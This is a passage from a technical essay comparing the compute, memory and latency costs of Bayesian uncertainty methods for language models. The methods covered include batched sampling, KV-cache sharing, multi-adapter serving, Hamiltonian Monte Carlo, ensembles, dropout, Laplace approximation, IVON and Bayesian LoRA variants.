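| Ten adapters | 16.07 GB | 162 ms | 5.2 ms | 1.21 s | 192 trillion |
| Ten full sets of weights | 160 GB | 162 ms | 48 ms | 9.8 s | 192 trillion |

The bottom row assumes a GPU with the speed of an H100 and enough memory for all ten sets of weights. Ten GPUs with one set each would produce the reply in about a second, but would require ten times the hardware. The bottom two rows involve the same amount of arithmetic, but one reply takes eight times as long as the other because, for a single user on an idle machine, the delay depends mainly on how many bytes the GPU has to fetch.

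These times are ideal ones, and measured savings are smaller. Kashaniyan and Jannesari (2026), in *Sample Count Is Not Enough*, had two small models answer school maths problems and compared one answer with a batch of eight:

| Model and GPU | Delay, one answer | Delay, eight answers | Energy, one answer | Energy, eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B on an A100 | 5.26 s | 7.64 s | 596 J | 975 J |
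| Phi-3-mini on a V100 | 5.06 s | 8.91 s | 631 J | 1,286 J |

Generating eight answers took 1.5 to 1.8 times as long as generating one and used 1.6 to 2 times the energy. Part of the extra delay probably comes from waiting for the longest answer. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) points out that a parallel batch is complete only when its longest text is. The software also ran far below the speed that memory bandwidth allows. Qwen needed about 20 ms per token, although an A100 can read its 1.5 billion 2-byte weights in 1.5 ms.

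On A100s, generating the eight answers in separate calls used 4.6 to 4.9 times as much energy as generating them in a single batch, and the 95th-percentile latency was about six times as high. Samplawski and colleagues ran their ten posterior samples one after another, which kept memory use at the level of a single adapter but accounts for part of the slowdown they measured for Bayesian adapters.

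### What samples can share

When a model with fixed weights samples several answers to the same prompt, it can process the prompt just once, because the prompt's keys and values are the same for every answer. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) introduced vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, which stores these keys and values once in a cache that all the answers share. Each answer then adds only the keys and values for its own tokens.

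However, an ordinary serving program still fetches the stored prompt separately for every answer at every step. With an 8,192-token prompt, the example's cache is 1.07 GB, and a step takes 8.0 ms if ten answers each fetch it separately, compared with 5.1 ms if they share one fetch. *Bifurcated Attention* (2024) pointed out this waste for many samples drawn from one prompt. *Read Once, Answer Many* (Zhao and Flanigan, 2026) removed it for a similar case, in which 64 to 256 questions concern the same long document. With CodeLlama-7B, the method was 3.7 times faster than the default version of a standard serving program on an A100, and about 6 times faster on a smaller GPU. The speedup was only 1.3 to 1.9 times on models with grouped-query attention, where several queries share the same keys and values and the cache is therefore already smaller. Most recent models, including Llama 3 8B, use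 grouped-query attention.

Weight samples usually can't share a cached prompt. An adapter in the first layer changes that layer's output, so every later layer computes different keys and values from different inputs, even if its own weights stay the same. Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, note that every change of adapter invalidates the cache, so the model must process the text again. Ten adapters in the example therefore take 162 ms to process the prompt instead of 16 ms.

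How much they have to repeat depends on the lowest layer that differs. If f is the fraction of the network's work from that layer upwards, S samples cost

(1 − f) + f·S

times as much as one. Altering every layer makes f equal to 1 and gives the full factor of ten. If the samples differ only in the top 8 of 32 layers, f is about a quarter and the factor is 3.25. If only the final matrix differs, the one that produces the token scores, the factor is about 1.6 in a model like Llama 3 8B, because that matrix is large. On a multiple-choice question with four options, only the four matching rows of the matrix are relevant, and ten samples cost practically the same as one.

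Last-layer samples also share a single text and a single cache during generation. At each step, the system averages their probabilities and picks one token. Samples that differ in lower layers can share a text too, but each needs its own cache and its own pass for every token.

An engineer could ignore the mismatch and let every adapter reuse the base model's cache of the prompt. Rajput (2026), in *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, tried this with two adapters on a model of 1.7 billion weights. With an 8,000-token prompt and the shared cache already in place, the time to the first token fell from 486 to 30 ms. Accuracy on school maths problems fell from 54.4% to 49.8%, but only by 0.8 points when the same adapter was trained a second time, so the size of the loss is uncertain. On questions about a supplied text, quality held up at 700 tokens but fell by 6.6 points at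 2,000 and by 4.5 at 8,000. Rajput did not test posterior samples. Sharing a cache would have a further drawback for them, because it would remove any differences in how the samples process the prompt.

*Activated LoRA* (2025) avoids the mismatch by training adapters that switch on only after a marker at the end of the prompt. Tokens before the marker keep the base model's keys and values, so any number of adapters can share them. Li, Greenewald and colleagues built this into vLLM and generated 16 tokens up to 58 times faster than with ordinary adapters. Ten samples from a posterior over such adapters could share the prompt's keys and values without approximation, but the posterior would still leave out any uncertainty about how to read the prompt. *LiveLoRA* (2026) describes intermediate designs, with systems that split the cache into a part common to all adapters and a part specific to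 each, and one that recomputes only selected layers.

This scheme suits the uncertain goals of contemplative AI. To score a user's new message under ten candidate goals, the system can keep the earlier conversation in the cache and append each goal in turn, followed by the message, without changing the weights. If a goal and the message together are 50 tokens long, the ten versions total 500 tokens and take about 8 ms in the example, less time than two decoding steps.

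### Many adapters in one batch

Companies that serve language models already run many adapters at once, because different customers have their own fine-tuned versions of the same base model. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes how this saves storage, since the server keeps one base model and a set of small adapters instead of a full model for each customer. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) explains that the server also does the base model's calculation for the whole batch together, then computes each request's small low-rank update and adds it to the result. Ten posterior samples could run in the same way, with each sample treated as a separate adapter.

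Adapters can add a lot of time to a decoding step, even though their small size suggests they should add almost nothing. In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) raised the number of different adapters in a batch of 256 requests from 8 to 128. The median step went from 21.9 to 48.8 ms on Llama-3.2-3B and from 35.7 to 80.0 ms on Mistral-7B. Much of the added time arises because the serving program launches enough blocks of GPU work for each adapter to serve the whole batch, however few requests use that adapter. An adapter with 10 requests needs one row of blocks but gets sixteen, and the other fifteen start and stop without doing any work. Matching the launches to the actual requests cut the time spent on adapters by about 28% when the batch used 128 of them.

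Reusing draws is important in a Bayesian system because it limits the number of adapters in each batch. If the provider draws ten adapters from the posterior once and uses them for every query, a batch contains ten adapters no matter how many users it serves. With fresh draws for each query, a batch serving 25 users would contain 250. But if the ten fixed draws are unrepresentative, they distort every user's answers in the same way, and further queries do not average the distortion out.

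*LoRazor* also saves time by dropping a request's adapter partway through the answer and letting the base model finish. Together with the better-fitted launches, this let the server handle up to three times as many requests, with an average accuracy loss of 1.8 percentage points. Dropping adapters would suit posterior samples less well, because the samples would then all run on the same weights and differ only in the text and cache they had built up so far.

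### When the server is busy

The extra answers in the example cost almost nothing because they used GPU capacity that would otherwise have been idle. A commercial provider uses that capacity to serve other users. Erdil assumes a GPU rents for $2 an hour. At that price, the formula gives $2.65 per million tokens when the GPU generates one text at a time, and just under 1 cent when it generates 295 at once. Actual prices lie between these extremes. Erdil cites a provider that offered Llama 3 8B in 2024 for about 20 cents per million tokens.

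Enlarging a batch uses otherwise idle arithmetic capacity until the batch reaches 295 texts. Thirty users with ten answers each make a batch of 300, and a step still takes about 4.9 ms. But if 295 users already fill the GPU, ten answers each make 2,950 texts, and the arithmetic takes 48 ms per step, as long as a step with ten full sets of weights takes for a single user. The provider can let everyone wait or rent ten GPUs, and either way generating the answers costs ten times as much.

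Long prompts bring the limit closer. The caches of 295 users with 1,000-token prompts come to 39 GB, more than twice the size of the weights, and the GPU also has to fetch them at every step. Newer hardware has pushed the arithmetic limit further away. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* notes that arithmetic speed grew faster than bandwidth between the A100 and the H100, so it now takes a larger batch to use the chip's full arithmetic capacity.

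Even on a full server, total computing does not always rise by a factor of S. With P tokens in the prompt and A in each answer, sampled answers that share the prompt multiply the work by

(P + S·A) / (P + A)

In the example, this factor is 3,000 / 1,200, or 2.5. If the model reasons at length and writes 10,000 tokens per answer, the factor is 9.2. With ten adapters that each reread the prompt, it is always ten. Someone who runs a model on their own computer mostly has to wait longer, though batching keeps the delay short, while a provider with a full data centre pays for nearly every extra token.

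### Sampling only the doubtful queries

Most queries are easy, and ten samples would only confirm the first answer. A system can instead answer once, apply a cheap check, and send a share p of the queries on for S extra samples. Measured in single answers, the average cost is

1 + p·S

With p at 5% and S at 10, the formula gives 1.5. With p at 20%, it gives 3. Drawing ten samples for every query from the start would take less compute only if p were above 90%. The formula leaves out the compute for the check, which is about right if the check uses probabilities from the first pass. It also counts each extra sample as a full query, so it overstates the compute for samples that share the prompt.

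The average does not show how uneven the delay is. In the example, 95% of users wait 0.98 seconds, but the rest wait about two seconds because their extra answers start only after the first is complete. The system could avoid this by starting all the samples at once, but it would then have generated most of them before it was clear whether they were needed. *MARS* (2026) makes this criticism of methods that draw answers one by one and stop when the vote looks settled. They reduce total computing, but they cannot shorten the wait in a service that launches every sample together.

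*PETS* (2026) tests a finer version of the idea, which gives each question its own number of sampled answers. Its online version learns from 30 practice questions, then draws four answers to each new question and uses them to decide how many more to draw. The method raised accuracy on hard reasoning benchmarks while using substantially fewer answers. Deciding how many to draw took between 1 and 5 seconds on the two benchmarks where it was timed, a set of graduate-level science questions and a mathematics competition. But four answers is a lot for a first check. If 5% of the questions then received ten more, the average would be 4.5 answers per question, compared with 1.5 if the first check used only one.

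*PETS* also reports that when the model's most common answer to a question is wrong, more samples mainly confirm the mistake. With a router, a confident error may never get extra samples. Suppose 100 of 1,000 first answers are wrong and the check flags 50 answers, of which 30 are wrong. Even if the extra samples corrected all 30, the error rate would fall only from 10% to 7%, and the remaining 70 errors would be the ones the model was most confident about.

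Samplawski and colleagues added heavy noise to medical images and examined the cases that a fine-tuned vision-language model got wrong. The ordinary point-estimate versions were still confident in their answers, while most of the Bayesian versions were much less certain. A router that relied on the point estimate's confidence would have failed to send many of these cases for Bayesian sampling, which could have exposed the errors. Rescaling the point estimate's probabilities with a temperature fitted on separate data removed much of the overconfidence, with almost no extra computation per query.

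A provider can look for missed cases by also escalating a random 1% of the queries that pass the first check, which raises the average cost from 1.5 to about 1.6. If the samples often disagree on those queries, the first check is too lenient. This method would still miss errors that every sample shares.

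## What does a distribution over every weight cost?

The comparison of ten answers, ten adapters and ten models left out the compute needed to produce the ten models. That amount differs greatly between methods. The most accurate method used hundreds of specialised chips for a small image classifier, while a recent one adds almost no compute to ordinary training.

### Markov chain sampling

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most faithful form of Markov chain sampling in use for neural networks, treats a weight setting as a ball rolling over a landscape. The height of the landscape at the setting w is

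U(w) = − log p(D | w) − log p(w)

so the most probable settings lie at the bottom of the valleys. The sampler gives the ball a random velocity v and moves it in small steps of size ε, where ∇U is the slope of the landscape:

v ← v − (ε/2) ∇U(w)
w ← w + ε v
v ← v − (ε/2) ∇U(w)

After many steps, the ball's position becomes a candidate for the next draw. An exact simulation would keep the ball's total energy, U(w) + |v|²/2, constant, but the finite steps introduce an error. The sampler corrects for this error by sometimes rejecting the candidate. If the energy has risen by 0.5, for example, the sampler accepts the candidate with probability e^(−0.5), or about 61%.

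The slope depends on every training example, so each small step takes an epoch, which is one full pass through the training set. Ordinary training makes hundreds of updates per epoch.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran the sampler for millions of epochs on hundreds of TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, to see what a nearly exact posterior looks like. A forum post, *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?*, says they used 512 TPUs and applied 20-layer networks to 60,000 images. The usual 20-layer residual network for small images has only about 270,000 weights. Training such a classifier normally takes around 200 epochs, so a million epochs is equivalent to 5,000 ordinary training runs.

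The resulting averages predicted better than either single ordinary networks or ensembles of them. Simple bell-curve priors worked well. But Izmailov and colleagues also found that the Bayesian networks did surprisingly badly on corrupted data, even though the method's main attraction is its caution on unfamiliar inputs. One likely reason is that weights attached to features absent from the training data keep their wide prior spread, so they disturb the output when corruption makes those features appear.

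### The cold posterior puzzle

A year earlier, *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) had cast doubt on whether the exact posterior was worth computing at all. Networks predicted better when the sampler aimed at a sharpened, or "cold", version of it:

p_T(w | D) ∝ exp( −U(w) / T ), with T below 1

At T = 1 this is Bayes' rule. Two weight settings with posterior probabilities of 60% and 40% get 69% and 31% at T = 0.5, and 98% and 2% at T = 0.1. As T approaches zero, only the most probable setting remains, which is the MAP estimate. If lowering T below 1 improves predictions, then using more computation to get closer to the true posterior makes them worse.

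Sommer and Rügamer attribute much of the effect to the choice of likelihood for classification and to how the experiments handled data augmentation, which means training on flipped or cropped copies of each picture. With augmentation, a network learns from many versions of a picture while the formula may count it only once, so the calculation can treat the data as weaker evidence than they are. Izmailov and colleagues got good results without cooling. The effect therefore seems to come more from how researchers specified the model than from Bayesian averaging, though computing an exact posterior for a badly specified model is still a poor use of computation.

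### Cheaper chains

Stochastic-gradient samplers estimate the slope from a small batch of examples and add random noise, z:

w ← w − (ε/2) ∇U(w) + √ε · z

Each step then takes about as much compute as an ordinary training step. Most of these samplers skip the test that rejects bad candidates. Sommer and Rügamer defend skipping it, arguing that the test rejects almost every candidate in a large network and that having too few draws causes more error than imperfect steps do. They admit that the methods are very sensitive to batch size, step size and the amount of noise.

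Sampling used to take 10 or 100 times as long as training. Starting the chain from an already trained network now only about doubles the total time. In a comparison on a tiny regression network, it took 35 separately trained networks to match a single chain.

A thousand draws of an 8-billion-weight model would fill 16 TB, which is practical to store on disk, but Sommer and Rügamer say that a query can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as it does with an ordinary network, even when the passes are spread over several processors. They want researchers to work on distillation, which would compress a large collection of draws into a small one that makes similar predictions. They also acknowledge that no one can confirm that a chain has covered the posterior of a large network. A chain that starts from one trained network may never move far from it.

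### Ensembles

A deep ensemble is a set of M networks, each trained in the ordinary way from a different random starting point. It averages their predictions with equal weight, as in model averaging, but uses the M trained networks instead of S draws from the posterior.

An ensemble of M networks, usually five or ten, multiplies training, storage and total computation per query by M. It needs no new algorithm, and the networks tend to end up in different low-loss regions of weight space. Izmailov and colleagues found that ensembles were closer to their near-exact posterior than variational inference with independent weights was.

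But each member of an ensemble is a point estimate, and all members are weighted equally, however wide or deep the loss minimum each one found. The ensemble therefore does not generally converge to the posterior as members are added. In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, Toure and Stephens (2026) trained a five-member ensemble to forecast air pollution in Beijing. Its prediction intervals contained the true value only 31% of the time, compared with 79% for variational networks.

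### Dropout at test time

Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, which discourages a network from relying too much on any one of them. Engineers normally turn it off afterwards. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same input S times:

output_s = W (z_s ∘ x) / (1 − ρ)

Here x is the input to a layer, ∘ multiplies entry by entry, and each entry of the mask z_s is 0 with probability ρ and 1 otherwise. The average over the runs is the prediction, and their spread indicates epistemic uncertainty.

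Training requires no extra computation if the network already used dropout, and only one copy of the weights has to be stored. Each query needs S forward passes, but they can share one fetch of the weights because the dropout masks change the activations, not the weights.

*UAT-LITE* (Hossain, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) ran fine-tuned BERT classifiers, which are transformers that read text but do not generate it, repeatedly on each input with dropout on. It also used the variation between passes to lower the attention scores of tokens with unstable representations. Average expected calibration error (ECE) on three language tasks fell from 0.107 to 0.096, and more than five passes helped little. Temperature scaling, which only rescales the output probabilities, achieved a lower ECE on familiar data.

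Dropout is weak as a posterior because an engineer chooses its width. Hossain and colleagues set the rates at 0.1 for embeddings, 0.2 for attention and 0.3 for the feed-forward layers. Doubling the training data would narrow a true posterior but would not change these rates. A network trained without dropout may also perform badly when dropout removes neurons.

### Curvature around a trained network

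The Laplace approximation starts from a finished network with weights ŵ and asks how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move away. At the bottom of a valley the slope is zero, so the leading term in the height is the curvature:

U(w) ≈ U(ŵ) + ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of U. Since the posterior is proportional to exp(−U), this approximation makes it a bell curve centred on ŵ with covariance H⁻¹. The flatter the curvature, the more uncertainty the data leave about the weights.

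The method leaves training unchanged and adds roughly one more pass over the data to measure the curvature. The curvature matrix has one entry for every pair of weights, so a small transformer with 9.9 million weights would need 98 trillion entries, which makes the full matrix impractical for whole networks. Practitioners usually keep only the diagonal, which adds one number per weight, or restrict the method to the last layer.

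Dropping the other entries can do real damage. Suppose that two weights each have a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the data show only that the two add up to 1, give or take 0.1. Then

H = [ 101 100 ; 100 101 ]

The full inverse gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.71, because one weight can rise if the other falls. Inverting only the diagonal ignores this and gives 1/√101, or 0.10, which is about seven times too small.

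Even the full matrix describes the shape of the loss only near the bottom of one valley. Training of large networks often stops before it reaches a true minimum. H can then give a negative variance, so researchers usually replace it with an estimate that is always positive.

### A mean and a spread for each weight

Variational inference learns the spread during training. Each weight gets a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and training minimises

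N · E_q[ average loss ] + KL( q ‖ p )

where N is the number of training examples, q is the bell curve being fitted and p is the prior. For a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each weight contributes ½(σ² + μ² − 1 − log σ²) to the second term. A weight left at its prior contributes nothing. Narrowing its spread to 0.01 adds 4.1, so the weight becomes certain only if the data reward it for that.

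At every training step, the program sets w = μ + σ·e, with a new random number e for each weight, and uses the resulting gradient to adjust μ and σ. Storage doubles, and both training and queries need one pass through the model for each draw of the weights. The fit also assumes that the weights are independent, so in the two-weight example it too gives 0.10 instead of 0.71.

For years the results were poor on large networks, and many researchers concluded that one had to choose between accuracy and good uncertainty. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, set out to refute this with an optimiser called IVON. The standard optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, which sets the step size. IVON replaces the second average with an estimate of the curvature, h, and obtains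 the spread from it:

σ = 1 / √( N (h + δ) )

where δ is the weight decay. With a million examples and h + δ = 0.01, the spread is 0.01. If h + δ is 100 times larger, the spread is 0.001. The optimiser gets the curvature almost free from the random draw it makes anyway. If the gradient tends to rise when the draw pushes a weight up, the loss curves upwards in that direction. An earlier method of this family needed the squared gradient of each individual example, which roughly doubled the cost of training.

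One draw per step is usually enough, and Shen and colleagues report computational costs nearly identical to Adam's. Their results for a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, allow a comparison with most of the older methods:

| Method | Networks trained | Numbers stored per weight | Passes per query | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 91.9% | 0.288 | 0.040 |
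| Laplace, last layer only | 1 | slightly over 1 | about 1 | 91.5% | 0.284 | 0.033 |
| Dropout at test time | 1 | 1 | S | 91.9% | 0.242 | 0.008 |
| Older variational method | 1 | 2 | S | 91.1% | 0.289 | 0.053 |
| IVON | 1 | 2 | S | 92.7% | 0.219 | 0.008 |
| Ensemble of five | 5 | 5 | 5 | 93.6% | 0.198 | 0.014 |
| Ensemble of five IVON runs | 5 | 10 | 5·S | 94.4% | 0.179 | 0.029 |

An early version of the last method won a 2021 competition that judged entries by how closely they matched a reference posterior computed on hundreds of TPUs. Dropout offers the best tradeoff in this table, since it matches IVON's ECE with half the storage. The older variational method uses more resources than ordinary training and brings no improvement.

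Part of IVON's benefit needs no extra passes. On ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, a network trained with Adam had an ECE of 0.066. Using only IVON's mean weights gave 0.035, and averaging 64 draws gave 0.022. But training with plain stochastic gradient descent gave 0.038 with a single setting of the weights, so most of the improvement from 0.066 to 0.035 could come from avoiding Adam.

### Language models trained with IVON

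Shen and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models from scratch on about 49 billion tokens. These models are similar to today's chatbots but smaller. Perplexity is the exponential of the NLL per token, so lower is better.

| Weights | Perplexity with Adam | Perplexity with IVON |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 18.1 | 17.9 |
| 355 million | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| 773 million | 13.0 | 12.6 |

The gains are modest, and the tuning may have favoured IVON slightly, since its settings came from a search on a smaller model while Adam's came from earlier work. But a distribution over every weight did not make these models worse or noticeably slower to train. Averaging several draws improved perplexity further only when there were more than eight. Getting that gain, or a measure of disagreement, requires running the model several times on every query. Shen and colleagues expect this extra computation to be hard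 to remove.

Later work has not increased the scale. *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) returned to the 125-million-weight GPT-2 and periodically corrected IVON's steps with gradients from a much larger batch. Perplexity dropped sharply whenever the correction began, but tripling the ordinary batch size gave about the same result with the same amount of computation. In adapter fine-tuning, *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON* (2024) found that the draw and the optimiser update together took 2.8 milliseconds, less than 1% of the time for a training step.

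The 773-million-weight GPT-2 appears to be the largest transformer that anyone has publicly trained from scratch with a distribution over every weight. Llama 3 8B has ten times as many weights, and Meta trained it on about 300 times as many tokens. IVON needs about as much memory as Adam, so its arithmetic doesn't rule out training at that scale, but nobody has shown that the training would stay stable.

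### Spreading the draws over more chips

Memory limits methods that use several draws per training step before training time does. Özdemir and colleagues reached this limit with a weather-forecasting transformer of over 200 million weights. A GPU with 40 GB of memory could hold only one weather map and two draws, and one epoch took about 40 hours.

Putting different draws on each GPU and averaging the gradients let eight GPUs handle 16 draws at 80% efficiency. That works out to about 50 hours per epoch, or 400 GPU-hours. Özdemir and colleagues did not train the weather model to convergence or report its accuracy, so their experiment shows only that such training can run.

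Averaging gradients across GPUs, with one draw on each, also changes the calculation slightly. If two draws give the correct answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, model averaging gives 0.5, but averaging the gradients trains the model as if the combined probability were the geometric mean, 0.3. This did little harm in the reported tests. For a small image transformer, calibration was better than with the usual way of dividing the work, because each GPU altered the training images differently.

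### Low-rank and rank-one posteriors

Toure and Stephens reduce the number of uncertain quantities instead. They write each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices, W = ABᵀ, and put a bell curve on each entry of A and B. The product is the whole layer, whereas LoRA adds such a product to a frozen matrix. For a 256 × 512 matrix, full variational inference stores 262,144 numbers, and a rank-16 version stores 24,576. Weights that share entries of A or B also vary together, which restores some of the dependence lost when each weight has its own independent bell curve.

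A rank-one posterior, an older design that they use for comparison, keeps an ordinary matrix and makes only its scaling uncertain:

W′ = W ∘ ( r sᵀ )

The vectors r and s have distributions, while W remains a point estimate. The same 256 × 512 matrix needs 131,072 ordinary weights plus two numbers for each of the 768 scaling factors, which adds about 1% to the parameter count.

They tested these designs on a four-layer transformer that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They also measured how well disagreement between draws separated the reviews from news articles, a kind of text the model had never seen. On this measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

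| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | NLL | Spotting news articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 9.9 million | 81.2% | 0.490 | 0.50 |
| Ensemble of five | 49.6 million | 82.5% | 0.434 | 0.66 |
| Full variational | 19.8 million | 75.2% | 0.552 | 0.62 |
| Rank-one | 10.0 million | 79.5% | 0.507 | 0.61 |
| Low-rank | 1.5 million | 80.6% | 0.527 | 0.64 |

Only the ensemble improved on the plain model's NLL, which reflects both accuracy and calibration. Full variational inference doubled the parameters and lost six points of accuracy. The test set has 872 reviews, so a gap of a point or less could easily be chance, but six points is too large for that. The plain model scores 0.5 on news articles by definition, because measuring disagreement requires more than one set of weights. None of the other methods separates reviews from news articles well.

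The low-rank model is small because its matrices are factorised, which would shrink a plain network too. The comparison leaves out a point-estimate version with the same factors, which would need about 0.7 million parameters. The savings in memory and time are also smaller than the savings in parameters. In a controlled test, the low-rank model had one-thirteenth as many parameters as the full variational one, but it used half as much memory and took only 9% less time per epoch.

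On intensive-care records, the low-rank design was better than an ensemble at detecting that newborn patients differed from the adults in its training data, scoring 0.80 against 0.74. Its NLL on adults was worse, at 0.433 compared with 0.300 for the ensemble and 0.284 for a plain network. Toure and Stephens find that strengthening the pull towards the prior may improve detection of unfamiliar inputs but worsen results on familiar ones, so the designer still has to tune a setting much like the temperature of a cold posterior.

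### Are full posteriors out of reach for large models?

Özdemir and colleagues call sampling-based Bayesian learning computationally infeasible for networks with billions of parameters, and Toure and Stephens consider Markov chains prohibitive for large models. Sommer and Rügamer argue instead that the field has underestimated sampling. They cite chains that matched or beat strong baselines on image networks, including a transformer with 22 million weights and a convolutional network with 73 million. On the transformer, sampling matched an ensemble's 77% accuracy and assigned higher probability to the correct answers.

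They answer the objection that nobody could store many copies of a model the size of GPT-5 by saying that an organisation able to train such a model can afford the disks. That is probably right about storage, but it doesn't help with queries, which they identify as the main bottleneck once sampling works. They also say that the benefit for open-ended writing is still unclear, and they expect a larger benefit in tasks where a language model chooses among fixed options.

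Sommer and Rügamer's largest example is a Llama 3 model in which the chain sampled 218 million of 8 billion weights. The model became better at recognising unfamiliar text, scoring 0.95 against 0.80 with ordinary training, but its loss on English text rose from 4.20 to 4.40. For models of this size, they recommend sampling only a small part of the weights and keeping the rest fixed at their trained values.

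## How much is saved by making only a small part of the model uncertain?

A full posterior for an 8-billion-weight model describes the uncertainty of 8 billion numbers. Bayesian adapters describe only the uncertainty of a low-rank adapter, or of part of one, and keep the pretrained weights fixed. This makes the distribution thousands or even millions of times smaller, and fitting it can take minutes on one GPU. The saving on each query is much smaller, because every sample must still run through the whole network.

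A model with 36 layers and a width of 4,096 might have rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices of every layer. The query matrix turns 4,096 numbers into 4,096, so its adapter matrices A and B have 32,768 entries each. The value matrix turns 4,096 numbers into 1,024, so its A also has 32,768 entries but its B has only 8,192. That makes 106,496 adapter weights per layer and 3,833,856 in total, about 0.05% of the model.

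### Adding uncertainty to a finished adapter

Laplace-LoRA, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the Laplace approximation to an adapter that has already gone through ordinary training. Samplawski and colleagues set out the steps. The method first measures the curvature F of the loss around the trained adapter weights θ̂, and combines it with λ, the strength of a bell-curve prior centred on zero:

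Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹

Σ, the covariance of the posterior over the adapter weights, would have about 15 trillion entries for 3.8 million weights. Laplace-LoRA therefore builds the curvature of each adapter matrix from two smaller matrices, one for its inputs and one for its outputs. In the example, these still contain about 1.8 billion numbers, nearly a quarter of the model's size, so the method needs further approximations to stay manageable.

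To answer a question x, Laplace-LoRA treats the network's scores f as a linear function of the adapter weights:

f(x) ≈ f̂(x) + J (θ − θ̂)

J contains the slope of each score with respect to each adapter weight. Since θ follows a bell curve, the scores do too, with covariance JΣJᵀ. The method draws scores from this distribution, applies softmax to each draw and averages the results. Suppose the trained adapter scores "yes" 2 points above "no", which softmax turns into an 88% probability of "yes". If the difference has a standard deviation of 2, the average probability is about 78%. The draws take almost no time, because each involves only a few scores and doesn't require another pass through the network.

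Training-free Bayesianization (TFB), which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2025, doesn't need the curvature. It first uses a singular value decomposition to factor the trained B into U diag(s) Vᵀ. The eight singular values in s measure how strongly B amplifies each of eight independent directions. TFB then replaces B with U diag(s) and A with VᵀA, which leaves the product BA unchanged, and adds random noise with a spread of σ_q / sᵢ to row i of the new A. Multiplying by the new B scales that row by sᵢ, so the noise in the layer's weights has the same size, σ_q, in all eight directions.

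A binary search finds σ_q, the single number that all layers share. Samplawski and colleagues tested a search between 0.001 and 0.2, starting at the midpoint, about 0.1. If the noise raises the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on a reference dataset by more than 0.3%, the search continues in the lower half of the range, and otherwise in the upper half. Ten steps narrow the range to a width of about 0.0002. Each step requires running the reference data through the model, but no gradients.

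This procedure measures how much noise the model's answers can tolerate, not how many weight settings fit the data. The reference dataset in this test was the fine-tuning set, where an overconfident adapter's loss may already be close to zero. If its NLL there is 0.01, the search allows a rise of only 0.00003. That may explain why TFB stayed quite overconfident after fine-tuning on small datasets.

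### Learning the uncertainty during fine-tuning

Bayesian LoRA by Backprop (BLoB), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, is variational inference applied only to A. Each entry of A gets a mean and a spread, while B remains a point estimate:

W = W₀ + B (A_μ + A_σ · ε)

Here ε is a fresh random number for each entry of A, and training adjusts B, A_μ and A_σ together. A factor β sets how strongly training pulls the distribution towards the prior. In the example, BLoB adds 2,359,296 spreads, one for each entry of A.

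ScalaBL, an earlier method by Samplawski and others, needs far fewer. It places eight uncertain numbers between B and A:

W = W₀ + B diag(s_μ + s_σ · ε) A

Each of the eight numbers sets how strongly the adapter changes the layer in one direction. The 72 adapted matrices therefore have 576 means and 576 spreads in total. A draw can make the layer respond more or less strongly to a feature of its input but, unlike a draw from BLoB, it can't change which feature the layer responds to.

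*Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses switches instead of adjustable strengths. The update is BDA, where D is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones, and training learns the probability that each switch is on. Eight switches allow 256 versions of each adapted matrix. A switch that can only be 0 or 1 has no gradient, so training replaces it with values between 0 and 1. In the example this method also needs 576 numbers. Turning off a fixed number of randomly chosen directions gave worse results than learning the probabilities, and the best number to turn off varied from task to task.

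The amount of noise can also depend on the input. Coscia, Löwe and Welling (2026), in *BaLoRA*, give each entry of A a variance of α(x) times its own square, where a small additional network computes α from the input x. They avoid drawing a random number for every entry. Since the layer only uses the product of A and x, it is enough to draw one number for each of the eight rows, with variance

dᵢ = α(x) · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ² xⱼ²

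For a row with entries 3 and 4, an input of 1 and 1, and α = 0.01, the output has a mean of 7 and a variance of 0.25, which is a standard deviation of 0.5. Drawing outputs directly in this way gives exactly the same distribution as drawing all 32,768 entries.

BaLoRA can also run without noise. The adapter then merges into the pretrained weights and adds no delay, but it gives no measure of disagreement. BaLoRA takes more computation to train. On an image transformer, it used 1.29 times the arithmetic of full fine-tuning, while an ordinary adapter used about as much as full fine-tuning. Coscia and colleagues measured only accuracy in their language tests. With Llama-3-8B, BaLoRA was more accurate than ordinary LoRA on all eight commonsense tests, scoring 78.6% compared with 71.2% on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions.

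The evidence for BaLoRA's uncertainty estimates comes from other fields. On four image datasets, its calibration error was within about 0.15 percentage points of ordinary LoRA's. BaLoRA's estimated uncertainty correlated modestly with its actual error in predicting the band gap of porous crystals, a property related to how well they conduct electricity. The rank correlation was 0.35, compared with 0.31 for an ensemble of ordinary adapters, which took several training runs instead of one.

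Lin and colleagues make both A and B uncertain. Their method learns a distribution over a small matrix U for each factor, then expands U into the full factor using two learned projections and added noise. If U is 8 by 8, 64 random numbers control most of the variation among the 32,768 entries of A. A normalising flow, an invertible function that reshapes a distribution, allows U's distribution to differ from a plain bell curve. The whole method adds about 420,000 parameters.

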